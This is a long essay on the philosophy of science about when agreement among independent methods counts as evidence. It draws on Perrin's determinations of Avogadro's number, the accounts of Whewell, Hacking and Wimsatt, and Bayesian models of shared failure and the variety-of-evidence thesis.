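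Van Fraassen argues that Perrin made the kinetic theory properly testable by supplying the missing value of Avogadro's number, N, and showing that several methods led to it. Before that, chemists knew only the relative masses of molecules, and by the 1890s some quantities in the theory took different values depending on how one calculated them. Van Fraassen finds it strange to treat Perrin's result as proof that molecules exist, since Perrin assumed they did when he set up his calculations.

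Hricko's *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science* explains that van Fraassen suspends judgement about unobservable things such as molecules, rather than denying that they exist, and doesn't call it irrational to believe in them. Some of Perrin's contemporaries may have accepted atoms in a similarly limited way. Ivanova's *Did Perrin’s Experiments Convert Poincare to Scientific Realism?* (2013) argues that Poincaré did not become a scientific realist even when he accepted the atom in 1912.

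An obvious reply to van Fraassen is that the agreement needs an explanation. He himself stresses that the measurements could have come out differently, no matter how tightly physicists built the theory. If N isn't the number of anything, it is hard to see why experiments with radium and with resin should give the same value for it. He can answer that science need not explain everything. But he cannot say that his own position stays closer to the evidence, because he admits that calling a theory right about everything observable also goes far beyond what scientists have observed.

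The dispute has less bearing on whether a claim will last. Van Fraassen concludes that Perrin ended the idea that physics might do better with a rival to atomic theories. A realist can agree and add that atomic theories lasted because molecules exist.

### One trusted method or several

Robert Hudson thinks that the quality of one method mattered more than the number of methods. As Chen and Hricko describe his view, Perrin trusted the height experiment and calibrated the others against it. Hudson holds that robustness reasoning is at best uninformative and at worst makes a bad assumption look well supported. Some of the history fits his account. Perrin believed that the height method could become as precise as anyone liked, and he judged Einstein's formula by whether it gave the same N.

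But the height method was not a very good standard. Its 1913 value was 13% too high, and more than half of the other twelve methods came closer to the modern figure. It also assumed that grains and molecules have the same average energy, and Perrin's main evidence for this was that the resulting value agreed with other values.

Coko replies to Hudson and the rest by tracing the order of events. Most philosophers, he says, have worked from translations of Perrin's 1909 paper and 1913 book, which present a finished argument. In early 1908 Perrin compared only two pressures, that of grains in a liquid and that given by the kinetic theory for the same number of gas molecules, and they were almost equal. When he reversed the comparison to calculate N, he got 6.7 × 10²³. One pressure came from observation and the other from a theory of gases, so Perrin was already using multiple determination before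 he had a list of values for N.

After that, N became a convenient way to compare his results with other people's. Any of the four further determinations available by late 1908 could have contradicted him, and Coko says it was a relief that none did. He also cites Perrin's remark that most of the physicists had worked at the same time without knowing one another's results, which is hard to reconcile with calibration. This is a good answer to Hudson but a weaker one to van Fraassen, because showing what Perrin meant to prove does not show that his results proved it.

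### What made the agreement strong

Coko uses this history to identify features that strengthen an argument from agreement. The table lists most of them alongside the evidence on N, including its weak points.

| Feature | In Perrin's case | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Number of methods | Thirteen by 1913 | Some were variations on one experiment |
| Independence of assumptions | Gases, grains, light and radioactivity called for mostly different theories | All the grain methods assumed equal average energy |
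| Independence of origin | Most of the early work went on at the same time | Later workers could have known Perrin's value |
| Reliability of each method | Perrin checked the size of his grains in several ways | The value from the sky was very rough |
| Precision of the result | A number that could have been anything from zero to infinity | None of importance |
| Closeness of the values | All within 25% of the modern value | Nearly all were too high |
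| Lack of unexplained discordance | Perrin confirmed the formula that Henri's results contradicted | He never found Henri's mistake |

Coko adds the complexity of the result, since witnesses who agree on a long story are more convincing than witnesses who agree on one word. He gives no rule for combining the features, and some depend on others. For example, close values are impressive only if the possible range was wide, since two people who each guess a coin toss will agree half the time.

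Coko's claim that there was "not even one discordant result" is too strong, because potassium and caesium ions gave low values. Those values had a plausible explanation, so the case for molecules survives.

### How support ran both ways

Perrin also used the agreement to defend the assumptions behind the measurements. The grains gave nearly the same N as gases, and he took this as evidence that grains behave like large molecules, that Stokes's law holds for them and that he had measured their size correctly. This reasoning looks circular, because he seems to trust the methods for giving the right number, which he trusts because the methods are sound.

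An example with two kitchen scales illustrates why this need not be circular. Suppose a cook has an old spring scale and an old balance, and doesn't know whether either works. She puts a bag of flour on each, and both read 340 grams. She now has more reason to believe that the flour weighs 340 grams and that both scales work, without having first assumed that either did.

In a simple example, each of two scales has an even chance of working, a broken scale is equally likely to show any of ten readings, and the scales do not affect each other. Agreement raises the probability that a given scale works from 50% to about 85%, while disagreement lowers it to about 33%. A circular argument would have led to the same conclusion whatever the scales read. Van Fraassen takes a similar safeguard from the philosopher Clark Glymour, who required that the same measurements, under the same theory, could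 have given a result that refuted the hypothesis.

The argument does become circular if someone adjusts one scale until it matches the other, and it also fails if both are likely to be wrong in the same way. Perrin's height and displacement calculations both used his measurements of the grains' radius, so the near-perfect match between the resulting values did little to support those measurements.

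Agreement on Avogadro's number was good evidence that a calculation gave roughly the right answer, but weaker evidence that each step in it was true. Lorentz's value agreed fairly well with the others, and his formula for long-wavelength radiation was correct, but quantum theory later showed that his assumption about the energy of electrons in a metal was wrong.

### What lasted and what physicists replaced

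Perrin's work involved claims of very different kinds, and physicists have kept only some of them.

| Claim | Support from Perrin's evidence | What physicists did later |
|---|---|---|
| Matter consists of separate molecules | Strong | Kept it |
| A gram-molecule of any substance contains N molecules, roughly 6 to 7 × 10²³ | Strong | Kept it and refined the number |
| The second law of thermodynamics is statistical | Strong, from the random movement of grains | Kept it |
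| Grains and molecules have the same average energy of forward motion | Good, at ordinary temperatures | Kept it within limits |
| Heat energy divides equally among all kinds of motion | Little, and other experiments contradicted it | Gave it up as a general rule |
| Molecules are hard spheres that obey Newton's mechanics | Little | Gave it up |
| All atoms of an element are identical and indivisible | None | Gave it up |

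Chen and Hricko reach a similar division by going through *Atoms* claim by claim. They conclude that Perrin established atoms and molecules only in a minimal sense, as separate particles too small to see. In their view he did this by determining how many there are in a given amount of a substance, because things that can be counted must be separate. Perrin made a related point in his 1926 Nobel lecture, which was that the laws of chemistry concern only proportions and would stay the same if every atom were a thousand times smaller, whereas a value for N gives atoms a definite size.

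A constant can appear in many laws without being a count of anything, as the gas constant R does, though it is the same for every gas. The work on radioactivity helps show that Avogadro's number is a count, because Rutherford and Geiger had counted alpha particles one by one.

Chen and Hricko also argue that the agreement did not confirm the kinetic theory, since Perrin used its equations only as tools. This goes too far, because if the equations had been badly wrong for grains, the experiments on height, displacement and rotation would probably have given very different values of N. The agreement supported the equations Perrin used, for the kinds of motion he measured and to the accuracy he reached, but gave little support to the rest of the theory.

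George Smith and Raghav Seth argue in *Brownian Motion and Molecular Reality* (2020) that Perrin measured the average energy of his grains and only assumed that molecules have the same average energy. This assumption came to look more doubtful as other methods gave lower values of Avogadro's number than the grain experiments did.

Perrin's assumption was a special case of equipartition, the rule that heat energy divides equally among all the ways a molecule can move. Physicists had known for decades that this rule conflicted with measurements on gases. Warming a gas by one degree takes more heat if the gas is free to expand than if its volume is fixed. For molecules with n ways of moving, equipartition makes the ratio of the two amounts (n + 2)/n. Hard spheres that only travel through space have n = 3, which gives a ratio of 1.67, but the measured ratio was about 1.4. Adding rotation and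 vibration did not solve the problem, and van Fraassen recalls that James Clerk Maxwell concluded in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis".

Quantum theory explained why energy is not always shared equally. A molecule can gain vibrational energy only in steps, and at room temperature the steps are too large for most molecules in common gases such as oxygen. For a resin grain drifting through water, the steps are so small that equal sharing holds almost exactly. Physicists could therefore give up equal sharing as a general rule and still accept it for the grains, which was all Perrin had needed.

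Perrin's list of values included one that Planck had calculated from black-body radiation. Planck's calculation assumed that energy comes in fixed units, which is incompatible with unrestricted equipartition, yet his value was close to the one from Perrin's suspended grains. Because both approaches gave roughly the same N, physicists could replace classical mechanics at the molecular scale without reconsidering how many molecules a mole contains.

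## Why Whewell, Hacking and Wimsatt treat agreement as evidence

Perrin's case shows that agreement can be strong evidence, but it does not explain why agreement in general counts as evidence. Three of the best-known explanations start from different examples. Whewell's favourite example was Newton's theory of gravity. Ian Hacking, in his 1983 chapter *Microscopes*, asked how biologists know that what they see is really in the specimen. Wimsatt looked for one idea to cover these cases and many others. The three disagree about which claims agreement supports, and so about which claims scientists should expect to keep.

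### Whewell on one hypothesis for different kinds of fact

Whewell thought that scientists always have to supply an idea of their own to connect their observations into a law. Tycho Brahe had recorded the positions of Mars, but Kepler found the planet's path only when he thought of joining them with an ellipse. An idea that comes from the scientist may be wrong, so Whewell needed ways to test it.

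Coko finds four tests in Whewell's work, each more severe than the one before. First, a hypothesis must fit all the facts that its author wanted to explain. Second, it should predict new facts of the same kind. Third, it should explain facts of a different kind without adjustment, which is consilience. Fourth, the theory should become simpler and more unified as scientists extend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* calls this last test coherence and gives two examples. Newton needed no new assumption to extend his theory from the Moon to the tides. But when chemists extended the phlogiston theory to the weights of bodies, they had to assume that phlogiston had negative weight.

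In 1846 astronomers used Newton's theory to predict the position of an unknown planet, Neptune. Whewell thought this success would be inexplicable if the theory were false. But the theory already dealt with planets, so Neptune was not a case of consilience, which requires a theory to account for a different kind of fact.

Newton's own argument had this feature. Kepler had found that the square of a planet's period T, the time it takes to go round the Sun, is proportional to the cube of its distance r. A body moving steadily in a circle accelerates towards the centre at the rate

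a = 4π² r / T²

If T² is proportional to r³, the acceleration is proportional to 1/r², so the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. Jupiter's moons follow the same rule, so a separate set of observations leads to the same law.

Falling bodies are a different kind of fact, and nobody had measured how stones fall in order to learn about the Moon. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone on the ground. If one force acts on both, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3,600 of the stone's 9.8 metres per second per second, or 0.0027. The formula above gives the same figure from the Moon's distance of 3.84 × 10⁸ metres and its orbital period of 27.3 days.

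For Whewell, then, separate kinds of fact must lead to the same hypothesis. A scientist can often adjust a false hypothesis to fit the facts he is considering, but he can't adjust it to fit facts he isn't considering, so it would be very unlikely to fit those too. Whewell wrote that "no accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence," and concluded that a hypothesis with this kind of support is certainly true and that the cause it describes really exists.

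Whewell compared successful prediction to working out the key to an inscription from its visible part and then reading the hidden part correctly. John Stuart Mill replied that someone might have contrived the inscription to carry two meanings, in which case a wrong reading that fitted the visible letters would probably fit the rest too. He thought that facts support a hypothesis to the same degree whether or not its author expected them. Mill overlooked how easily people tailor hypotheses to facts they already know. But the second meaning in his inscription is much like an unconceived alternative, which consilience can't rule out.

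Whewell also claimed that no false hypothesis had ever achieved consilience, although Coko points out that Whewell's own best examples, Newton's gravitation and the wave theory of light, are not strictly true. Coko suspects that Whewell's deeper reason for trusting consilience was religious. Whewell believed that God made the world according to certain ideas and planted the beginnings of the same ideas in human minds. If so, people can think of only a limited number of hypotheses, and a wrong one is unlikely to explain two different kinds of fact. Without this belief, consilience is still good evidence but doesn't guarantee truth.

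The main danger with several measurements of one quantity is a false assumption that they share. Consilience brings different facts under one hypothesis, and it can mislead if the hypothesis is so flexible that its supporters could make it fit anything, which is why Whewell did not allow adjustments. He also took consilience to support a hypothesis as a whole, while the agreement on Avogadro's number gave only limited support to the theories behind the calculations. The two kinds of evidence can overlap, since Newton's figure for the Moon is also a second measurement of the Earth's pull.

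*Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* (1985) argues that later writers use "consilience" to mean something considerably different from what Whewell meant. In its analysis, a theory gains exceptionally strong support when scientists have to stretch its concepts to explain new facts, roughly as Newton did when he extended the idea of weight to the Moon.

### Hacking on the same dots under two microscopes

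Biologists have not always had reason to trust their microscopes. Hacking recalls that in 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow one in his laboratory because he thought everyone who looked through it saw something different. As late as the 1860s, microscopists still disagreed about whether certain globules were part of living matter. The globules turned out to be artefacts produced by the instrument.

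Hacking's main example comes from his first experience in a laboratory. Under a low-powered electron microscope, small dots appear in blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Biologists call them dense bodies, which means only that they are dense to electrons. To find out whether they were artefacts, Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer compared them under two kinds of microscope. He mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. He then took specimens in which the dots formed a striking pattern, added a fluorescent stain and photographed them with a fluorescence microscope, which records the light the stain gives off. He used the letters to match pictures of the same piece of cell and found the dots in the same places under both microscopes.

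The two microscopes depend on almost unrelated physical processes. Hacking argued that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same arrangement of dots when the dots were not in the cell. The arrangement matters because two faulty instruments could easily agree that a slice contained a dot somewhere, but not on the positions of a whole group. Skaer had no motive to make the pictures match, because he had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, and he changed his mind within five minutes of examining the pictures.

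The evidence was not perfect. Hacking admits that dense bodies do not show up under every technique. They are also only about 150 nanometres across, and an ordinary light microscope blurs details smaller than about 200, so the fluorescence pictures could confirm where the dots were but not their exact shape. Both sets of pictures came from the same slices, so damage from the slicing might have appeared in both. But Hacking says that the electron microscope shows dense bodies without any staining or other preparation, which makes this less likely.

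He based another argument on the grid itself. A manufacturer draws a large grid in ink, with a letter in each square, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but a dozen kinds of microscope all show the lines and letters that the manufacturer drew. Hacking says he knows the image is correct "because we made the grid to be just that way". Nobody knew beforehand what the platelets should look like, but the grid can be used to check the microscopes, as a shopkeeper uses a one-kilogram weight to check her scale. If the microscopes get the grid right, biologists have some reason to trust them with things that nobody made.

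Hacking thought that this kind of agreement supports belief in entities more than in theories. The platelet argument involves no theory with many correct predictions, so it differs from the argument, common among philosophers, that such a theory must be true because its success would otherwise be a miracle. One can accept that dense bodies exist without any idea of what they are, which biochemists have to find out by other means. Similarly, few biologists know much optics, and they learn to trust a microscope by using it, for example by pushing a fine glass needle into a cell and watching the needle go through the cell wall.

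Claims of this sort are easier to keep when theories change. Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 that microscopes form images by diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes small objects or gaps. Earlier microscopists had a quite different theory, yet much of what they had seen was really there. Hacking also reports a story from the philosopher Heinz Post about the field emission microscope, which makes pictures of large molecules. Physicists first thought the pictures were essentially shadows and later decided that diffraction produced them, but they still accepted the pictures as correct.

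Biologists have also kept dense bodies, which they now know store serotonin and other substances. Doctors count them under the electron microscope to diagnose some bleeding disorders. But the original claim had so little content that there were few ways it could be wrong, and pictures alone cannot supply the missing content. In 1947 *Life* magazine printed what it called the first photograph of the gene, but the biologist Gunther Stent later remarked that nobody at the time understood genes well enough for the title to make sense.

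In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, the critic van Fraassen (2001) compares microscope images to reflections and rainbows. People can see and photograph a rainbow, but there is no coloured arch in the sky. When a tree is reflected in a lake, we can also look at the tree and check that the reflection resembles it. Nobody can see a microscopic creature without an instrument, so he thinks we may leave open whether the image resembles anything.

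In an earlier reply, from 1985, he suggested that people may have adjusted one kind of microscope to match another, so that the agreement between microscopes is no coincidence. He also found the grid argument circular. Hacking trusts the image because the shrinking process is reliable, but part of his evidence that it is reliable is that people have checked the results with microscopes.

William Seager, who wanted to strengthen van Fraassen's reply, called it formally correct but fundamentally unsatisfying. One reason may be that adjusting two microscopes on other specimens might make them agree in general but could not produce the platelets' particular pattern of dots. Van Fraassen's alternative explanation, that the same specimen produced both images, is enough for a biologist who only wants to know whether another kind of microscope is likely to show the same pattern.

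Van Fraassen has a better example in physics. Experiments by Perrin, Rutherford, Millikan and others led people to picture matter as made of tiny, lasting individual particles that move about. Quantum theory later undermined this picture, because even the number of particles can be indefinite and can depend on how the observer is moving. Physicists kept the electron but gave up much of what they had believed about it, which shows that belief in an entity can last even when beliefs about its nature change.

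*Did Hacking Convert?* discusses a later account by Hacking that sounds much less realist. He asked why laboratory sciences become stable even though experimenters can change so many parts of an experiment. His answer was that the theories and equipment come to support one another. On this account, some results may last because scientists developed the instruments and the theory together, which is nearly the opposite of independence.

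### Wimsatt on robustness as a test of what is real

*Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012) reprints the 1981 paper in which Wimsatt tried to bring all such cases together. He began with ordinary perception. We take a table to be real because we see and feel its edges in the same place. Few illusions deceive several senses in the same way, and those that do, such as dreams, are not consistent over time or between people. Wimsatt thought agreement between the senses also explained why seventeenth-century philosophers believed that shape and size, which we can both see and feel, belong to objects themselves, while colour and taste, which each depend on one sense, are partly in us.

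Wimsatt generally held that robust things, those detected by several independent methods, are probably real, because a fault in one method would not normally produce the same false result in another. Unlike Whewell, he thought this test could fail.

One of Wimsatt's examples has not held up well. The psychologist Donald Campbell had proposed that a social group is real if different methods find the same boundaries, and Wimsatt illustrated this with Martha McClintock's 1971 study of 135 women in college dormitories. According to Wimsatt, the women's menstrual cycles synchronized in 17 groups, which matched the groups of women who spent most time together. But later researchers have mostly failed to find such synchrony, and critics have pointed to errors in the original statistics. The women's cycles were therefore probably not a second way of detecting their friendships, though the friendships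 were real.

Wimsatt illustrates his procedure for testing robustness with an example from space photography. Scientists combined many pictures of Mars so that random specks cancelled out and whatever stayed in one place stood out. This worked for the surface of Mars, but the small moon Deimos disappeared because it had moved between pictures. The method was reliable only for things that kept still. Since the scientists knew that Deimos existed, they could explain its absence and change the program to find it.

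The example also shows why the methods need to be independent. A scratch on the lens would have appeared in the same place in every picture, as clearly as a crater. More pictures from the same camera would not have exposed the mistake, but a different camera probably would have.

Wimsatt used a comparison from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1868 that reasoning should be like a cable of many thin fibres rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. Wimsatt pointed out that a chain of reasoning is usually even less reliable than its weakest step, because a mistake could occur at any step. If each of m steps has a chance p of being wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance of at least one mistake is

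1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

An argument with ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of error, has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. But if k independent arguments support the same conclusion, and each has a chance q of failing, the chance that they all fail is qᵏ. For three arguments that each have a 40% chance of failing, this is about 6%.

This is why Wimsatt distrusted the ideal of deriving a whole science from a few axioms. Removing unnecessary assumptions makes a theory more elegant, but it also leaves fewer derivations and makes them longer. He preferred the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of a theory to a bridge with more parts than it needs, so that if some fall out, the rest can be connected another way. Most theories Wimsatt knew contained contradictions, and in standard logic any claim follows from a contradiction. He suggested that scientists can still use these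 theories because the contradictions do not undermine claims that have other support.

The same reasoning lay behind his suggestion that the most robust laws will last. But several derivations protect a law only if some of them survive the change of theory. Five derivations from Newtonian mechanics would not help much once physicists replaced it.

A claim can also last for a reason that has little to do with evidence. Soler and colleagues describe what Wimsatt calls generative entrenchment, in which so much other work depends on something that scientists would find it very hard to do without. An entrenched claim may survive even if only one argument ever supported it. Anyone who studies old theories to see whether robust claims lasted therefore has to ask whether entrenchment, rather than robustness, could have preserved them.

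Wimsatt warned mainly about pseudo-robustness, in which methods agree but are less independent than they seem. He described a debate in biology in which a dozen models agreed largely because they shared false assumptions. He considered undetected dependence one of the most important problems for his method, since even the best investigators can miss it for a long time. The biases of different methods can also hide one another.

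### Levins's models and Orzack and Sober's objection

Wimsatt took the term "robust" from Levins, who was addressing a practical problem when he wrote about independent lies. It is often unclear which results of a mathematical model of a population reflect the biology and which come from the simplifications, whereas everyone knows that distances on a map correspond to real distances and that the colours are arbitrary. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He used this approach to study how wide a range of conditions a species comes to live in. Changes over time, patchy surroundings and low productivity could all have similar effects, because each made the environment more uncertain.

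Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is not data. As Houkes and colleagues report, Orzack and Sober argued that agreement may reflect "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world". They also questioned whether such models can be independent. Two models that give competing descriptions of the same population are not logically independent, because if one is true, the other is false. In practice, modellers who change one assumption have to keep others fixed to get a result.

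Levins's models could agree with one another even if no real population behaved as they predicted. This objection doesn't apply to Hacking's microscopes. The same platelet affected both instruments, so the pictures could have shown different patterns if the platelet had not contained the dots.

An example from ecology shows how modellers can lose independence between methods without noticing. According to the Volterra principle, something that kills predators and prey at the same rate, such as a general pesticide, makes prey more common relative to predators. Biologists first derived this from equations for whole populations, and Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman later obtained it from computer models that follow individual animals. Houkes and colleagues describe an argument that modellers rejected a version that did not produce the principle in favour of a more sophisticated one that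 did. If they chose the model because it produced the principle, its agreement with the equations is not further evidence.

Houkes and colleagues report a general consensus that agreement among models does not by itself confirm a claim about the world. Levins's method still has uses, since disagreement among models, for example, helps a modeller find the assumption responsible.

### What the accounts share and where they conflict

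Whewell, Hacking and Wimsatt all argue that agreement would be a strange coincidence if the claim were false, and their arguments all require some kind of independence. Whewell wanted a hypothesis that nobody had adjusted to fit the new facts, which is close to independence of origin. Hacking wanted physical processes with almost nothing in common, which is closer to independence of assumptions. Wimsatt's definition allows both.

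None of the three solves the problem of unconceived alternatives, though Whewell's religious belief gave him a reason not to worry about it. Hacking reduced the problem by claiming very little about the things he believed in, and he said that even agreement among several microscopes is not conclusive. Wimsatt accepted that his method would sometimes fail.

Whewell, Hacking and Wimsatt disagree most about theories. Whewell thought a theory gained support when it brought separate facts under one cause. Hacking's argument depends on keeping the physics of different microscopes separate, and he thought biologists could believe what they saw without a theory that unified it. Wimsatt was willing to apply his test to theories as well as objects, but only to one part of a theory at a time.

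Whewell's, Hacking's and Wimsatt's standards lead to different conclusions about the ether. Whewell considered the wave theory of light one of the best cases of consilience, and in his day it included an ether for the waves to travel through. By his standard, physicists had excellent reason to expect the whole theory to last. By Hacking's standard, they had no such reason to believe in the ether, because no instrument had detected it. Wimsatt would ask which assumptions each derivation needed. Physicists could calculate the bright and dark bands behind a narrow slit by adding waves together, without knowing what the waves travelled through, so the success of these calculations supported the wave equations much more than the ether.

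## How much agreement should raise confidence

The chance that several methods would agree on a false claim depends on how often each method goes wrong and how often they go wrong together. If scientists can estimate both, they can calculate how much agreement should raise their confidence. The inputs are usually rough estimates, but the calculations show which estimates matter most.

### The likelihood ratio

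The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence, E, supports a claim, H. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

To use the likelihood ratio, one first turns the claim's probability into odds, then multiplies the odds by the ratio. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a ratio of 10 raises those odds to 10 to 9, which is a probability of about 53%.

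Suppose that a true claim passes every test, and that a false claim passes any one test with probability f. If the tests are probabilistically independent, a false claim passes all n of them with probability fⁿ, and the likelihood ratio is

1 / fⁿ

If f is 0.1, each further agreeing method multiplies the ratio by ten. Five agreeing methods give a ratio of 100,000, which would raise the probability of a claim from 10% to 99.99%.

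This is far too optimistic if the methods have a weakness in common. A shared failure is a condition that makes several methods err together and in the same direction, like the slow church clock that misled two witnesses. Let c be the probability of a shared failure that would make the claim pass every test whether or not it is true. Otherwise, with probability 1 − c, the methods err independently. A false claim then passes all n tests with probability c + (1 − c)fⁿ, so the likelihood ratio is

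1 / (c + (1 − c)fⁿ)

The table gives the ratio when f is 0.1.

| Agreeing methods | No shared failure (c = 0) | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 17 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.9 | 20 |

However many methods agree, the ratio cannot go above 1/c. If c is 0.05, two methods give a ratio of about 17, and adding more can raise it only to 20. Five methods would then raise confidence in a claim from 10% to 69%. At that point, a scientist should look for the weakness her methods share instead of adding similar ones. If she could reduce c from 0.05 to 0.01, her first two methods alone would give a ratio of 50. But she can seldom measure c, because the most dangerous shared failures are those that nobody has noticed.

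Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed in *Too good to be true* that more agreement can even weaken the evidence. This happens when good methods sometimes miss a true claim. Suppose that each method passes a true claim nine times in ten, that f is still 0.1 and that c is 0.05. The ratio rises to about 15 with three agreeing methods, then falls to 8 with ten and 3 with twenty. About two of the twenty methods should have missed the claim even if it was true, so perfect agreement suggests that something other than the truth produced it. Gunn and colleagues also studied the repeated tests used to check that large numbers for encryption are prime, and found that some analyses had underestimated the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴.

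### Agreement on a number

Agreement on a number is usually stronger evidence than agreement on yes or no, because a faulty method has so many wrong values to land on. Suppose that faulty methods would scatter their results evenly on a logarithmic scale over two powers of ten, so that a result between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100. The values within 15% of a given number take up

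(log 1.15 − log 0.85) / 2 ≈ 0.066

of that range, where log is the logarithm to base 10. A faulty method therefore has about a 6.6% chance of landing that close. The chance that four independent ones all do so is 0.066⁴, or about 2 in 100,000. If the four could only give yes or no, and did so at random, they would all give yes one time in sixteen.

The figure of 2 in 100,000 assumes that someone chose the number beforehand. If the first method supplies the number, only the other three have to match it, and the chance rises to about 3 in 10,000. The first figure would also be 16 times as high if faulty methods scattered over one power of ten instead of two.

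Shared failures still limit the strength of the evidence. If there is a 1% chance that something has pushed all four methods to the same wrong number, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100. But such failures are probably rarer when methods produce numbers than when they produce yes-or-no answers, because the methods must all be wrong by about the same amount, not just in the same direction.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, describes someone who weighs herself on several bathroom scales. They all show 300 pounds, much more than she expected. She should believe them, because they come from different manufacturers and suppliers, so she has no reason to think they share a fault, and separate faults would be very unlikely to all add the same amount.

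### Clues that count against each other

Methods can rest on entirely different assumptions without being probabilistically independent. Stegenga and Menon illustrate this with an invented murder case. Half of the suspects live in La Jolla, San Diego. The detective finds that the murderer has blond hair and type A blood, and compares these traits with what she knows about the suspects.

| | Suspects from La Jolla | Other suspects |
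|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60% | 40% |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

Either clue alone, the hair or the blood, raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. If the clues were independent, the two together would raise it to 69%. But few of the La Jolla suspects have both features, so together the clues lower it to 33%. The dependence comes from how the features are distributed among the suspects, since examining a hair and testing blood have almost nothing in common as methods and both gave correct results.

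Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived and do not suggest that such cases are common. They also argue that scientists will often find it hard to check whether probabilistic independence holds, because they would need to know how often the results would occur together if the claim were true and if it were false. They add that even when independence holds, it guarantees only that two favourable results support a claim more than one does. The increase may be far too small to justify believing the claim.

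### When varied evidence is weaker

Most people assume that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than uniform evidence. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis, and several have found exceptions. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann 2002) compares two positive results from one doubtful instrument with one positive result from each of two such instruments.

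Their figures fit the following example. An archaeologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a smithy once stood in a field. If it did, there is a 90% chance of iron under a certain patch of ground, and if it did not, a 10% chance. Her metal detector has a 20% chance of working. A working detector beeps if and only if there is iron, while a broken one beeps one time in five whether or not there is iron. If it beeps, the probability of a smithy rises to 65%. If she goes over the same patch again and it beeps again, the probability rises to 80%. If she instead checks the patch with a second detector that has the same chance of working, and that one beeps, the probability rises to only 77%.

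One detector does better because its second beep is also evidence that it works. A broken detector would rarely beep twice running, so the probability that hers works rises from 20% to 76%. With two detectors, the probability that each one works rises only to 46%. More generally, if r is the probability that an instrument works and a is the probability that a broken one gives a positive result, a single instrument does better when

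(1 − a)(1 − r) > 1/2

This can never happen if the instrument is more likely to work than not.

Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often biased in one direction rather than random. If a broken detector either always beeps or never does, a second beep from the same detector leaves the probability of a smithy at 65%, so using a second detector is clearly better.

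However, bias causes trouble for another kind of variety, testing different consequences of a hypothesis. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, give figures that also fit the archaeologist. Suppose that her detector now has a 75% chance of working, and that a broken one has a one-in-three chance of being stuck on and is otherwise stuck off. Each patch now has a 33% chance of containing iron if there was a smithy and a 1% chance if there wasn't. A beep over the first patch raises the probability of a smithy from 50% to 79%. Testing the same patch again is bound to give the same result, so the probability doesn't change. But if the detector also beeps over a second patch, the probability falls to 67%.

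The probability that there was a smithy falls after the second beep because finding iron in both patches would be unlikely even if there had been one. The second beep is better evidence that the detector is stuck on. She had good reason to trust the detector at first, when the probability that it was stuck on was 8%, but that probability rises to 39% after one beep and 67% after two.

Claveau and Grenier used models to compare testing two consequences of a hypothesis with testing one consequence twice. Testing two supported the hypothesis less in 28% of the possible combinations of values when the results came from one instrument, and in 18% when they came from separate instruments. These percentages give every combination equal weight, so they don't show how often the problem arises in real research. The problem cannot arise if a consequence is at least as likely to appear when the hypothesis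 is true as to be absent when the hypothesis is false. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best "an exception-prone rule of thumb".

Claveau had also found cases where gradually making sources more independent weakened the support they gave. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, showed that Claveau's way of measuring partial independence was inconsistent, and that these cases disappear with a better measure. This correction does not affect the example of the archaeologist's two patches, which does not involve partial independence.

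Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider medical trials that may be biased because the drug's manufacturer paid for them. In their model, a biased trial can still give an unfavourable result, and an unbiased one still makes random errors. Two favourable trials from one source are better evidence than two from different sources if a favourable result is stronger evidence when it comes from a biased trial than from an unbiased one. This might happen if the company's trials were much larger. The probability that the source is biased doesn't affect which pair is better evidence.

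These exceptions do not show that scientists should generally prefer uniform evidence. Most occur because scientists also learn about the instrument from repeated results. They learn less this way if they have already checked the instrument on something they understand, as Hacking's microscopists did with the metal grid.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Independence may also be the wrong way to describe useful variety. Schupbach points out in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that many of the experiments on Brownian movement were nearly identical. Brown changed the kind of particle and kept almost everything else the same, so the experiments shared most of their possible faults. If vibration was moving the pollen from one plant, it would probably move the pollen from another. Yet each change helped to show that molecules were responsible.

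In Schupbach's view, a new method adds useful variety if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results left open. Scientists must expect the same result again if the favoured hypothesis is true, and a different one if the rival is true. For example, Brown's experiments with powdered minerals ruled out life as the cause of the particles' motion, which pollen from other plants could not have done, even though the experiments were otherwise like his earlier ones.

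Schupbach shows that a hypothesis gains more support when a new method's result rules out a rival explanation that was plausible to begin with and fitted the earlier results well. Ruling out an explanation that nobody took seriously adds almost no support, however different the new method is.

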